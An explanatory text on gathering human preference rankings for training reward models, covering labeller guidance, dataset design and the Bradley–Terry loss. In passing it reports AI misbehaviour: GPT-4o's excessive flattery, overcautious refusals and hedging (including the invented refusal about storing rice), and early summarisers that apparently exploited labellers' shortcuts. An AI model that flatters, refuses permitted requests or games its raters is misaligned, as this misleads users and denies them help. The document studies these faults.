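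Pairs whose outputs differ too much in quality can also waste labels. Once a reward model reliably scores a real explanation of the moon landing above a list of further questions, another thousand such pairs will barely change it. But the Llama 2 researchers considered accuracy on clearly different outputs the most important for improving the chat model, and they trained the reward model to separate the scores of such outputs by a wider margin. These views are compatible because errors on very unequal pairs do the most damage, while pairs the reward model already gets right add little. A pair can also be obvious to a labeller but difficult for a reward model, as the safety model's 64.6% shows. A developer could estimate how useful a pair would be by scoring it with the current reward model before paying anyone to read it.

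Nie and colleagues removed pairs of replies that differed too much in length or number of emojis, because the reward model might otherwise have learned to score replies on those features instead of on their quality.

### Why rankings go stale

An early policy may respond to the moon-landing prompt with a list of other questions, so early rankings mostly train the reward model to score answers above non-answers. Once tuning has fixed that fault, the policy's outputs all answer the question and differ in accuracy, tone or length. The old rankings are still correct, but they hardly cover these differences. The policy may also develop habits that no labeller has ranked, and the reward model's scores for these are unreliable.

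Meta collected comparisons for Llama 2 in weekly batches in 2023. Its researchers warned that a reward model's accuracy can fall quickly on outputs unlike those in its training data, so before each new round of tuning they collected rankings of outputs from the latest chat models, retrained the reward model and used it to tune the next version. They produced five main versions this way and eventually collected about 1.4 million comparisons of their own.

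Discarding old data can also make a model worse. Up to the third version, Meta tuned each model only on high-scoring outputs from the version before, and the third version became worse at writing rhyming poems. Meta then brought back the best outputs from all earlier versions and says this solved the problem, but gives no figures. For Llama 3, Meta ran six rounds. It trained the reward model on rankings from all of them, but used only the latest batches for direct preference optimisation, which tunes the policy directly. This is probably because a reward model benefits from training on many kinds of output, while steering a policy away from outputs it no longer produces has little effect.

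### When all the outputs share the same values

Even fresh outputs from the right model can be too similar to reveal differences in people's preferences. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, give the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people would like a reply that draws on their faith, while others would prefer a secular one. If every output is secular, even carefully chosen labellers can't express a preference for a faith-based reply.

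To measure the problem, the researchers surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. They wrote 60 everyday prompts, and each person saw 20 of them in a local language. Each prompt came with four outputs: Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct's default reply and three others chosen to represent two opposite values and a balance between them. Most prompts tested one of two dimensions from the World Values Survey. The first runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones, and the second from physical and economic security to self-expression.

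The researchers then had 21 language models answer the same prompts freely. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, judged which side of the balanced output each answer fell on. It was right 80–91% of the time on outputs whose values the researchers already knew. People in every country varied widely on both dimensions, while almost all the models' English answers leaned secular and towards self-expression. The range of the models' scores covered only 41% of people's.

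Some of that contrast may come from the method. People chose between outputs that the researchers had deliberately made different, whereas the models generated text freely. The main analysis also excluded every case in which a person chose Llama's default reply, which removed many of the cases where people were happy with what a model produces. Each person's score rested on only about seven prompts per dimension, so chance alone could create some spread. But none of this explains why the models leaned the same way, and it is this shared lean that matters for collecting rankings. When the researchers sampled four outputs independently from one model, on average only 15% of the sets contained an output with traditional values, and 30% contained one that emphasised security.

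Sampling more randomly did not reliably help, because it varied the words more than the values. Zhang and colleagues instead had the model write all four outputs at once, with the instruction "Generate four responses that represent diverse values." They call this negatively correlated sampling, because one kind of output makes another of the same kind less likely. The method raised the figures from 15% to 60% and from 30% to 53%, although the instruction named no particular values.

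They also tested whether the more varied outputs helped models learn. They took prompts from PRISM, an existing preference dataset, and paired them with outputs sampled in three ways: independently from one model, independently from 21 models, and from one model using the new method. They tried to tune models towards each of the four values. With independently sampled outputs, the tuned model beat the original about half the time, no better than chance. With the new method, it won around 70–90% of the time in the experiments that changed the model's parameters.

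These experiments are good evidence that a model can't learn to prefer a quality from outputs that don't differ in it. But GPT-4o both chose the preferred outputs and judged the results, so the experiments don't show that people's rankings would have worked equally well. Requesting diverse outputs is also in tension with the advice to rank what the policy currently produces, since the policy wouldn't give those outputs by default.

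Zhang and colleagues used the method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons. In the first turn of each conversation, labellers saw three outputs from the new method and one default reply. They answered some prompts written in advance, so that the researchers could compare their choices, and wrote others themselves to add more realistic requests.

### Crowds, small teams and specialists

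A developer can train a small team closely and answer its questions day by day, as OpenAI did with its 40 contractors for InstructGPT, but each person's habits then affect a noticeable share of the data. In a large crowd, each person's habits affect less of the data and the labellers can come from more places, though each gets less training. Specialists can catch errors that other labellers miss, but they are harder to find and usually cost more.

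Crowd labellers can be trained and paid well. Community Alignment had 3,603 labellers, who earned between $28 and $90 an hour depending on their country and education. All of them were trained and took attention tests, and staff audited the labellers' written reasons for their choices.

Wang and colleagues blame the low quality of some early public datasets partly on crowdworkers and volunteers who had little supervision. They also say that these datasets used weak models and simple prompts, so it is hard to tell how much the labellers were at fault. They argue for specialists by pointing out that leading AI companies were still hiring them in 2025, despite having the strongest models. This shows that the companies believed specialists were useful, but Wang and colleagues did not test whether specialists and generalists would label the same comparisons differently.

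### How Nvidia built HelpSteer3-Preference

HelpSteer3-Preference shows how these choices fit together. It contains 40,476 samples, each with a prompt and two outputs from different models in the pool of 17. The researchers chose models whose licences allowed commercial use. They divided the samples into four subsets:

| Subset | Samples | Source of prompts | Extra requirement for labellers | Vendor | Where labels cluster |
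|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 18,638 | WildChat-1M | None | Scale AI | Clear preferences |
| Science and engineering | 4,918 | WildChat-1M | Relevant degree | Scale AI | Clear preferences |
| Programming | 8,857 | ShareGPT | Software engineering experience | Scale AI | Clear preferences |
| Multilingual | 8,063 | ShareGPT | Fluency in the language | Translated | Near a tie |

WildChat-1M contains a million chatbot conversations and runs to April 2024, a year later than ShareGPT. The programming subset covers 14 programming languages, most commonly Python, and the multilingual subset covers 13 natural languages, most commonly Chinese.

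Three to five labellers judged each sample independently. They compared the two outputs on a six-point scale, from the first being much better to the second being much better, and explained their choice in 10 to 50 words. They could not choose a tie, but they could reject both outputs. They could check facts with a search engine but could not use AI tools. After filtering, the researchers averaged the three labels that agreed most closely and rounded the result.

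Over 6,400 labellers in 77 countries or regions took part. The samples kept after filtering needed about 121,000 to 202,000 judgements, or roughly 20 to 30 per labeller, compared with rankings for nearly 1,300 prompts per person in InstructGPT. This limited the influence of any one person's quirks, but it also meant that most labellers had little practice at the task. Wang and colleagues don't report hourly rates, but they say that Scale AI sets pay according to skill, project and local living costs, and that labellers on Translated earn at least their local minimum wage.

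Of the two vendors, Scale AI produced labels that clustered around one output being "better" than the other, in either direction, whereas Translated's clustered around zero. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its labellers, deliberately or not, to make stronger judgements, or that the multilingual prompts may have been easier, so that the two outputs differed less in quality.

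The programming subset gives some support to the first explanation, because its prompts also came from ShareGPT but its labels look like the rest of Scale AI's. However, ShareGPT's multilingual prompts may have been easier than its programming ones. Labellers also couldn't choose zero, so a final label of zero means that they preferred different responses. The cluster at zero could therefore reflect mild disagreement as well as caution. To tell which explanation is right, both vendors would need to label the same samples.

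If the first explanation is right, a reward model that learns from the strength of preferences could learn a vendor's habits as if they were a difference between languages. Vendors can matter for demonstrations too. Meta's researchers found that the demonstrations they bought for Llama 2 could lead to markedly different model performance depending on the vendor.

### Careless labellers, and labellers who use AI

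*How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) models a labeller who judges some items carefully and chooses at random for the rest. Suppose careful labellers would choose output A 90% of the time. A labeller who pays attention to 80% of items will choose A 82% of the time (0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 50%). Random answers weaken the signal but don't reverse it. Deliberately choosing the worse output lowers this figure twice as much per item, so a labeller who did this on only 10% of items would also choose A 82% of the time.

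In September 2026, press reports based on anonymous sources described several kinds of bad labelling. In *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) reported for the technology site 404 Media on contractors who rate and critique outputs for OpenAI. He had seen internal documents and spoken to three contractors, two of whom said that people had lost their work for using AI to do it. One contractor, who admitted using AI, shared what appeared to be a termination letter citing problems with the "authenticity" of the work. Mercor, which had employed two of the contractors, told Cox that it bans the practice and removes anyone it confirms has done it.

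A fourth contractor, who had worked for various AI companies, told Cox that they had either chosen answers at random or deliberately picked the worst. The article does not identify this person as an OpenAI contractor. In a longer version of the quotation in International Business Times' *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work*, the contractor wondered how much difference this made when hundreds of others were also rating outputs. Neither article states how many people were removed or gives evidence of an effect on any model, so they show that these things happen but not how often.

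Developers can catch careless work with attention checks or by comparing several labellers' answers to the same item. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how people want models to use remembered information, discarded 151 of 972 judgements (16%). The reasons included failed attention checks and other abnormal behaviour, but also incomplete pairs of outputs, so the figure doesn't measure carelessness alone. When three to five labellers judge each sample, as in HelpSteer3-Preference, a random answer will often stand out, but this comparison is impossible with only one labeller per item.

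Labellers who use AI are harder to catch. According to Cox, people who check other contractors' work are instructed not to use AI detection tools, on the grounds that they are unreliable, and to look instead for a pattern of signs such as repetitive wording, heavy use of em dashes and very fast completion. These signs are most useful when labellers write comments, because a bare choice between two outputs contains no wording to inspect. Comparing labellers' choices may not help, since people who consult the same AI model will tend to agree. Wang and colleagues note that GPT-4 favours its own outputs and those of models trained to answer like it, so labellers who relied on it could produce labels that share this bias and still look consistent.

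## Writing the guidance that labellers rank by

Even a careful labeller who knows the subject can produce rankings the developer doesn't want, because people mean different things by a "better" answer. The guidance has to set out the criteria, which one takes priority when they conflict, and when exceptions apply. Labellers also need to know when to record a tie, when to skip a prompt, and whom to ask about cases the guidance doesn't cover.

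### Four answers about rice

In this invented example, a user asks how to store cooked rice, and the model produces four outputs:

| Output | Content |
|---|---|
| A | Cool the rice on a shallow tray, put it in the fridge in a sealed tub within an hour, and eat it within a day or freeze it in portions. Reheat it until it steams. If you left it out overnight, thorough reheating will make it safe. |
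| B | Cool it quickly, put it in the fridge within an hour and eat it within a day. |
| C | The same advice as B, spread over three paragraphs, with repeated reminders that fridges differ and that the user may want to check elsewhere. |
| D | Sorry, I can't give advice about food safety. |

A is the most complete answer, but its last sentence is false because bacteria that grow in rice at room temperature can produce a toxin that survives reheating. B and C are correct, though C is long and hedged. D declines to answer.

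| What the guidance puts first | Ranking (best to worst) | Comparisons reversed, out of six |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | A, B, C, D | (starting point) |
| Truthfulness | B, C, D, A | 3 |
| Caution in answering | C, B, D, A | 4 |

With truthfulness first, A falls below even D, which helps nobody but contains no false statement. The labeller then orders B, C and D by helpfulness. If the guidance rewards cautious answers, C's reminders lift it above B as well. (D gains nothing from this, because it doesn't answer.)

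The outputs and the labeller are the same in every row, but changing the priority reverses at least half of the comparisons. The reward model is trained on the order without the reason for it. Training on many records like the truthfulness row would tend to make it score a refusal above a detailed answer containing a mistake. Many records like the caution row would tend to make it score reminders and disclaimers highly, even on questions with a plain answer.

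### Priorities and exceptions

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) describes a predecessor of the Nvidia dataset discussed in the previous section and reproduces much of its guidance. The guidance gave labellers four criteria in strict order of priority: following the instructions, correctness, formatting and clarity.

Under this guidance, the answers to the rice question rank B, C, A, D. D comes last because it doesn't do what the user asked, and A comes third because it does what the user asked but contains an error. This is the truthfulness ranking with A and D swapped. Putting instruction following above correctness makes a refusal rank below a wrong answer, which is reasonable for most requests but not for dangerous ones. The four criteria don't include harmlessness, so a labeller ranking answers to a dangerous request would need another rule.

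A strict order of criteria is easy to apply, but it lets a trivial error outweigh any gain in clarity. OpenAI's evaluation guidance for InstructGPT avoids this with an exception that lets an output win if it is much more helpful and only slightly less truthful or harmless, provided the task is not in a high-stakes field.

Each of those conditions is hard to apply to output A. Its error is slight if the labeller considers how little of the answer is wrong, but not if the labeller considers that someone might eat rice that has sat out all night. Ouyang and colleagues ended their list of high-stakes fields with "etc.", so labellers could either include food safety or leave it out.

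Suppose a labeller decides that the error is slight and the field is not high-stakes. The ranking still depends on how big a difference in helpfulness counts as "much":

| Outputs that A is much more helpful than | Ranking | Comparisons reversed from helpfulness first |
|---|---|---|
| None | B, C, D, A | 3 |
| D | B, C, A, D | 2 |
| C and D | B, A, C, D | 1 |
| B, C and D | A, B, C, D | 0 |

Four labellers could follow the same sentence of guidance in good faith and produce four different rankings, with some putting truthfulness first and others helpfulness. More careful wording would help a little, but a worked example would probably help more, such as one showing that a single sentence of unsafe advice is never a slight error.

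An exception of this kind can also produce choices that don't fit into any ranking. Suppose answer A has no errors, B is somewhat more helpful but has one trivial slip, and C is more helpful still but has two. A beats B and B beats C, because each gain in helpfulness is too small for the exception to apply. But C may be much more helpful than A and still only slightly less truthful, so C beats A. A labeller who sees the pairs separately will record this cycle, while one who ranks all three together has to break the rule for at least one pair.

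### Definitions and worked examples

Labellers can't tell much from the name of a criterion until the guidance gives examples. For Ouyang and colleagues, being helpful included answering the question the user meant to ask, even if it was badly worded, and not assuming that "the president" means the American one. They also counted long, rambling answers as less helpful, which would keep output C below B. Their definition of harm covered damage to property, the environment and important institutions as well as to people.

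The guidance used two example emails to show labellers when a model may make things up. If a user asks for a polite reply to an email, the output should not invent the excuse that the user is busy this week but free next weekend. If the user asks for an email to Socrates, the model can invent any context, which a blanket rule against invented details would have forbidden.

Wang and colleagues used worked examples mainly to show how strong a preference should be. Their labellers could call one output slightly better, better or much better than the other. In one example, a user asks for a list with lower-case letters as markers, starting from D. The output that uses lower-case letters counts as much better than the other, which uses capitals and wrongly claims that respiration can increase the amount of oxygen in the air. The example also shows that a format the user requests counts as an instruction,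 and following instructions is the most important criterion. Other formatting ranks third.

Examples can also seem to conflict with the rules. Under the same guidance, labellers should choose "slightly better" only if the outputs are equally correct, and an incomplete answer counts as less correct than a complete one. Yet one example rates a longer explanation of photosynthesis as only slightly better, partly because it gives additional facts. This rating fits the rules if the additional facts go beyond what the user asked for, but labellers have to work that out for themselves.

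The same guidance is more precise about hedging. When a question has no definitive answer, labellers should prefer the output that expresses uncertainty. This condition would stop C from gaining credit for its reminders, since the advice to refrigerate rice promptly is not in doubt. It would also be an obvious remedy to try for InstructGPT's hedging on easy questions.

### Ties, skips and pairs of bad answers

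Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI encouraged labellers to record ties. If two outputs were about equally helpful but untruthful or harmful in different ways, labellers were to give the lower rank to the one more likely to harm the people affected, and to record a tie if they couldn't tell. Wang and colleagues at Nvidia did not allow ties, because they wanted labellers to look harder at small differences. If two outputs seemed otherwise equal, labellers were to prefer the shorter one.

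Forcing a choice didn't remove the close calls. When the researchers averaged the labellers' judgements of each pair, as they later did for HelpSteer3-Preference, 22% of the samples rounded to zero, typically because labellers had chosen different outputs. The researchers dropped these samples from training, much as OpenAI had dropped its ties. Forcing a choice still had a benefit, because if labellers keep choosing the same output in a pair that looks equal, the difference is probably real, and a tie would have hidden it.

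Guidance also needs a rule for prompts that labellers can't judge. InstructGPT's labellers marked 7.9% of the prompts used for the training rankings as ambiguous, and could skip a prompt if it was too unclear. Nvidia's labellers could also mark both outputs as invalid. In one example, a user asks what time it is in Singapore when it is 1 pm in San Francisco, and the outputs give 8 pm and 10 pm. The right answer is 4 or 5 am the next day, depending on daylight saving time, so neither output should be preferred.

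This keeps the reward model from learning that 10 pm is a good answer because it beat 8 pm. It also excludes from the rankings any prompt on which the model fails completely. A developer could send those prompts to people who write demonstrations, so that the model trains on at least one correct answer to each.

### Edge cases and versions

Labellers will meet cases that nobody anticipated. Questions about these are settled quickly in a shared chat room like the one for InstructGPT, and everyone present sees the answer. But a labeller who joins a month later may never read it, and someone studying the dataset afterwards almost certainly won't. Decisions made in chat need to go into the written guidance, preferably with the case that prompted them.

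Revised guidance can contain remnants of older versions. For a separate test of toxic language, OpenAI's researchers asked labellers to score how plausibly an output continued a piece of text. The printed instructions introduce a scale from 0 to 2, then define scores of 1, 4 and 7, and later refer to a plausible continuation as one that would score 2, which is the top of the first scale but near the bottom of the second. The researchers most likely changed the scale without updating every reference to it. All 19 labellers who answered OpenAI's survey said their instructions were clear, so developers shouldn't rely on labellers to report this kind of fault.

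The fields that labellers filled in also changed during the InstructGPT project, so some prompts lack some of the labels. Version numbers like the one in the moon-landing record help developers handle such changes. If the developer decides in week six that unsafe advice is never a slight error, they can use the version numbers to find earlier rankings that may put A above B and need relabelling or dropping.

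OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public document on how the company wants its models to behave, is an example of versioning. OpenAI updates it in response to feedback and publishes dated editions, so readers can compare them. Developers rarely publish their working instructions to labellers in this way. A general statement of good behaviour also leaves out much of what a labeller needs, such as whether response A's error is serious enough to rank it below response D.

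### How much to leave to the labeller

A developer can also write very little guidance. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai et al., 2022) describes how Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, collected its early preference data. The researchers largely let crowdworkers decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant. They expected human feedback to be most useful where people have complex intuitions that are easy to elicit but hard to turn into rules. Long guidance might replace those intuitions with the researchers' own attempt to describe them.

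Bai and colleagues at Anthropic relied more on choosing the right people. They conjectured that workers who wrote well and had interesting conversations with the model would also judge its answers well, so they assessed workers mainly on how sophisticated and varied their conversations were, not on how often they agreed with others about which answer was better. However, a good conversationalist could easily be a poor judge of facts.

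They did explicitly tell workers that "lying isn't helpful" and to try to reward only answers that were both helpful and honest. But they didn't expect much fact-checking, and workers often preferred answers containing broken web addresses, which they could have checked with one click. The instruction had little effect on errors workers weren't looking for. Nvidia's guidance, by contrast, required labellers to search the internet when they were unsure whether an answer was correct.

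Anthropic spared workers the hardest trade-off, helpfulness against harmlessness, by having them judge only one of the two in each task and collecting the two kinds of data separately (*Constitutional AI*, 2022). For the harmlessness tasks, workers wrote prompts meant to draw out bad answers. The researchers then had to make the trade-off themselves when they chose how much of each kind of data to train on.

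With separate labels for each criterion, the developer could work out every ranking in this section without asking anyone to label again. For the answers about rice, labellers would record whether each one contained an error, how complete it was, whether it hedged and whether it declined. Ouyang and colleagues collected some labels of this kind with their yes/no questions. Wang and colleagues had labellers rate each of two outputs for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity before choosing between them.

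These labels take longer to collect, and somebody still has to decide how to combine them. A fixed formula may also miss interactions between criteria, such as an error mattering more when the question is about food safety. The Nvidia results suggest that separate labels don't necessarily improve a reward model. A model trained to predict all five ratings scored 92.4 on RewardBench, a test of whether reward models can pick the better of two outputs, while one trained on helpfulness alone scored 93.0. The difference in helpfulness ratings also had a correlation of 0.90 with the labellers' overall preferences. Separate labels may still help with diagnosis, or if the developer expects priorities to change.

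How detailed the guidance should be depends partly on whose judgement the developer wants to capture. A developer who wants to learn what labellers think can leave the guidance open, while one who already knows how the model should behave can spell that out for labellers to apply. Detailed guidance is better for the rice example, since a crowdworker's intuition about reheated rice may well be wrong. Open guidance makes more sense for a poem or a joke, where there may be nothing to collect beyond labellers' intuitions.

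### Project Lily

A leak in September 2026 revealed part of the more recent guidance. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), published by 404 Media, describes hundreds of contractors who read real ChatGPT conversations and assess possible replies for OpenAI. Cox had seen instruction guides, internal chat channels and the rating system. According to one guide, an excellent response shows an understanding of what the user wants and is helpful, accurate, clear, natural and "appropriately warm".

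The contractors read the user's prompt, summarise what they think the user is asking for, and then rate and critique several replies. When two InstructGPT labellers disagreed, a researcher couldn't easily tell whether they had different standards or had understood the prompt differently. Written summaries from both would show which it was. The contractors rate each reply from 1 to 7, according to *Inside Project Lily*, IBTimes Australia's summary of Cox's report. These ratings also rank the replies, with ties where two get the same number.

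Much of the guidance concerns how ChatGPT talks to users. Cox reports that contractors are training it to flatter users less and to stop presenting itself as human. Excessive flattery had been a serious problem with GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model. Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses* adds that contractors also look for patronising tones, too many emojis and "AI-speak". ChatGPT is allowed to say that it found some information, but not that it has opinions "as a chef" or knows what the user is going through.

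Labellers applying these rules must separate warmth from claims to experiences the model hasn't had, which can be difficult. Suppose a user writes that a parent has died. "I know what that's like" is warm but makes such a claim. "I'm sorry, that must be very hard" is warm without making one. Many replies will be less clear-cut. One contractor also told 404 Media that the guidelines kept changing and often contradicted themselves. The complaint is believable, because Ouyang and colleagues often had to revise much simpler instructions, but it comes from one anonymous person.

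Accuracy seems to get less attention than the guide's definition implies. According to Tom's Hardware, contractors flag obvious mistakes but don't otherwise grade whether replies are correct, though other teams may check that. Output A could do well because it is clear, natural and helpful, and many people would not notice that its last sentence is wrong. If OpenAI trains on these ratings, it would need other data to correct the error.

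The leaked documents are good evidence of what OpenAI was asking for in 2026, but they don't include a measurement of how the ratings changed ChatGPT.

### Does guidance change the model?

Most of the evidence that guidance shapes behaviour comes from developers explaining a fault after they found it. A typical case is OpenAI's early work on summaries, in which the models that Ziegler and colleagues tuned in 2019 mostly copied whole sentences from the source text. Labellers liked the results, but the researchers suspected that the models were exploiting simple rules of thumb that labellers used. A copied sentence is nearly always faithful to the source, and a labeller can check it at a glance, so labellers short of time would have had good reason to prefer it.

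Stiennon and colleagues responded in 2020 by working much more closely with their labellers, and Ouyang and colleagues later did the same for InstructGPT. Labellers often preferred the later summarisers' output to the summaries Reddit users had written. Closer supervision probably helped, but Stiennon and colleagues also used larger models and changed how they collected comparisons, so the two projects can't be used to measure by how much.

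OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives a similar explanation for refusals, attributing both unsafe answers and excessive caution partly to underspecified instructions to labellers. This is plausible because labellers without a rule for borderline requests will make up their own. One may favour a firm refusal, another a refusal with an apology, and another a careful answer, so a reward model trained on their combined rankings would have no clear boundary to learn.

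Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) also argue, in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, that imprecise instructions can make a model overcautious or judgemental. They split the desired behaviour into narrow rules, such as that a refusal should not judge the user, and used a language model to check outputs against them. They report a better balance between safety and usefulness than with human feedback alone. Because their method both made the rules more precise and replaced the labellers for this part of the training, the result doesn't show how much better guidance would help human labellers.

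Anthropic's separate datasets provide somewhat stronger evidence, because its researchers trained one set of models on helpfulness comparisons alone and another on both helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. *Constitutional AI* reports that the second set was significantly more harmless, so what labellers are asked seems to matter a good deal. But the harmlessness data also included new prompts written to provoke bad answers, which could explain some of the improvement.

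### The reasons labellers gave

After choosing an output, each labeller wrote down why. Wang and colleagues used a language model to classify 6,618 of these explanations. The model classified 90.1% as mentioning qualities close to those in the rating scheme, 5.9% as mentioning matters of style such as friendliness or humour, and 1.4% as mentioning agreement with the user or imitation of the user's writing. The researchers took this as a sign that their guidance had focused labellers on substance.

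The 90.1% figure doesn't cleanly separate substance from style. It includes explanations that described an output as informative (63.7%) or truthful (16.0%), but also ones that described it as well written (38.0%), concise (19.7%) or well structured (13.5%), and many people would consider good writing and structure to be matters of style. An explanation could count in more than one category.

The labellers also had good reason to explain their choices in the terms the guidance approved. They had just rated both outputs for helpfulness, correctness and the other criteria, and the guidance included sample explanations that used the same terms. A labeller who liked an output because it was friendly might have described it as clear. People often find a good reason for a choice after they have made it, and they can sincerely believe that reason.

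The study does not compare these explanations with ones written under different guidance, so the figure for style might have been just as low without this guidance. For a better test, researchers could make a correct answer friendlier without changing its content, and count how often labellers then preferred it. If friendliness changed many choices but few explanations mentioned it, the explanations would be a poor guide to why labellers chose as they did.

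### What comparisons of the interface show

In the same dataset, labellers both rated and compared the same outputs. When two outputs had the same helpfulness rating, labellers still had a consistent preference between them in 45.5% of cases, so asking them to choose revealed differences that the five-point scale had missed. Wang and colleagues also report, without giving figures, that reward models trained on preferences inferred from ratings performed comparatively poorly in their early experiments.

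The position of an output on the screen may also have affected labellers' preferences. They preferred the second output in 41.6% of samples and the first in 36.5%. They may have been more impressed by what they read last, or stronger models may have produced more of the second outputs, which would also explain the higher helpfulness ratings of those outputs. Showing each pair in a random order would have separated the two explanations with almost no extra effort.

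A developer can test new guidance in a small trial before tuning anything, by randomly assigning labellers to the old or new version and having them rank existing outputs for a few hundred prompts. Disagreement between the two groups should be compared with a baseline, because people disagree even under identical instructions. InstructGPT's labellers agreed on about 73% of comparisons, so two of them would differ on about 27% with no change in the guidance. If labellers using different versions differ on 30%, the revision has probably done very little, but if they differ on 45%, it has changed what the reward model will learn.

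This would measure the effect on labels, but the effect on the tuned model could be smaller or larger. *SpecEval* (2025) tests models against their own developers' published rules by generating prompts for each rule and checking the responses. It reports significant gaps between the rules and the models' behaviour. One of its examples is the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which made the model more flattering although OpenAI's published rules opposed flattery. OpenAI blamed how it had weighted different feedback signals, a choice it made after collecting the feedback.

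## Turning rankings into a training signal

A developer makes many choices between collecting a ranking and tuning a policy on it, including how to weight feedback signals. The first is the format of the labeller's answer, which limits what anyone can later extract from it.

### What the labeller records

Suppose a labeller reads four explanations of why the sky is blue, and finds A the best, B and C equally good, and D the worst. A developer could collect this opinion in any of these formats:

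| Format | The labeller's work | What it keeps | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full ranking | Reads four texts and orders them | Up to six comparisons | The size of each difference |
| Single comparison | Reads two texts and picks one | One comparison | The size of the difference, and the other two outputs |
| Graded comparison | Reads two texts, picks one and marks how strongly | One comparison and its rough size | The other two outputs |
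| Separate ratings | Reads four texts and scores each | Rough sizes and an absolute level | Differences too small to change a score |

Ouyang and colleagues chose full rankings to speed up collection, though they don't report how much time this saved. The six comparisons in a ranking of four outputs are not independent, because someone who ranks A above B and B above D has also put A above D, perhaps without comparing them. Six independent choices could come out in 64 ways, but only 24 of these are possible orders of four outputs. The other 40 contain a cycle, such as A over B, B over D and D over A.

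In Nvidia's HelpSteer2-Preference dataset, Wang and colleagues found that ratings and graded comparisons largely agreed. When labellers called one output much better than the other, the helpfulness ratings differed by three or four points on a five-point scale in 93.4% of cases. When they called it slightly better, the ratings most often differed by one point (58.0%). Both formats pick up large differences, so the choice between them matters mainly for close calls, where labellers often had a consistent preference between outputs with equal ratings.

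### From one ranking to five comparisons

The ranking of the sky explanations, A > B = C > D, contains five strict comparisons: A over B, A over C, A over D, B over D, and C over D. OpenAI dropped ties, so B against C contributes nothing. This loses a little information, since a tie suggests that the two scores should be close. A developer could keep that information by counting the tie as half a win for each output.

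To learn from these comparisons, a developer needs a formula that connects the reward model's scores to the labellers' choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. If the reward model gives A the score r_A and B the score r_B, then

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ turns any gap between two scores into a probability. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. A negative gap gives less than 50%.

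Training looks for the scores that make the labellers' actual choices as probable as possible. If the comparisons were independent, the probability of all five choices would be the product of their separate probabilities. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum, and reversing the sign gives a quantity to minimise, called the loss. For one comparison it is

loss = −log σ(r_preferred − r_other).

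Suppose the reward model currently scores A at 1.5, B and C at 0.5, and D at −0.5:

| Comparison | Reward gap | Predicted probability | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | 73% | 0.313 |
| A over C | 1 | 73% | 0.313 |
| A over D | 2 | 88% | 0.127 |
| B over D | 1 | 73% | 0.313 |
| C over D | 1 | 73% | 0.313 |

The mean loss is about 0.28. A reward model that gave all four outputs the same score would have a loss of 0.69 on every comparison, and one that assigned these scores in reverse order would have a mean loss of 1.48.

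Each training step changes the scores in proportion to how far the predicted probability of the labeller's choice falls short of 100%. Ranking A over B pushes their scores apart with a strength of 0.27. Ranking A over D has a strength of only 0.12, because the reward model already predicts that result fairly confidently. B's win over D pushes its score up as much as its loss to A pushes it down, so these cancel. The next step would raise A's score and lower D's.

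### What the size of a gap means

The loss on a comparison always falls as the gap widens, so one unopposed ranking would push the scores apart without limit. Contrary choices on the same or similar outputs are what stop this. If labellers prefer A to B a share p of the time, the average loss is

−p log σ(z) − (1 − p) log(1 − σ(z)),

where z is the gap. This is lowest when σ(z) = p, which means that z = log(p/(1 − p)). A 73% share gives a gap of about 0.99, and a 90% share gives about 2.20. (A 73% share is different from the 73% agreement rate among InstructGPT's labellers. Two people who each choose A with a probability of 73% agree only 61% of the time.)

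The learned gap therefore measures how often one output beats another, not how much better it is. In one pair, the answers might differ only in a spelling mistake, which 90% of labellers notice and mark down. In another, one answer might give dangerous advice about reheating rice, but only 73% of labellers choose the safe answer because the rest don't spot the error. A reward model that fits both shares exactly will penalise the spelling mistake more than twice as much as the dangerous advice. A 73% share can also come from pooling labellers with opposed preferences.

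Graded comparisons are a partial remedy because the developer can use the labeller's stated strength of preference in the loss. Wang and colleagues compared two ways of doing this, setting the strength m to 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". The margin loss, which Meta introduced for Llama 2, subtracts m from the gap before applying σ, so a "much better" output must score well over three points higher for the loss to be small. Wang and colleagues' own scaled loss multiplies the ordinary loss by m, which has the same effect as showing the reward model a "much better" pair three times. If the gap is 1, a "much better" pair has an ordinary loss of 0.31, a scaled loss of 0.94 and a margin loss of 2.13.

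They trained a 70-billion-parameter reward model with each loss and tested it on RewardBench, where higher scores are better:

| Loss | Trained on comparisons alone | Trained on helpfulness ratings first |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Margin | 91.5 | 93.0 |
| Scaled | 92.7 | 93.7 |

The model trained on helpfulness ratings alone scored 93.0, so neither format was clearly better alone. The best result in the table came from using both. The scaled loss may have done better than the margin loss because it uses preference strength without requiring a gap of any particular size. But these differences are small and come from one test, with fewer than 7,000 training pairs.

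Labellers' written reasons didn't improve the scores. Wang and colleagues also trained models to compare two outputs in words before naming the better one. These scored 88.1, compared with 90.0 for a version trained to name the better output without giving reasons.

### Why one prompt's comparisons stay together

The Bradley–Terry loss treats comparisons as separate pieces of evidence, which led to overfitting when Ouyang and colleagues first trained a reward model on InstructGPT's rankings. They shuffled all the comparisons into one dataset, and after a single pass the model had learned details of the training examples that didn't help it predict new ones.

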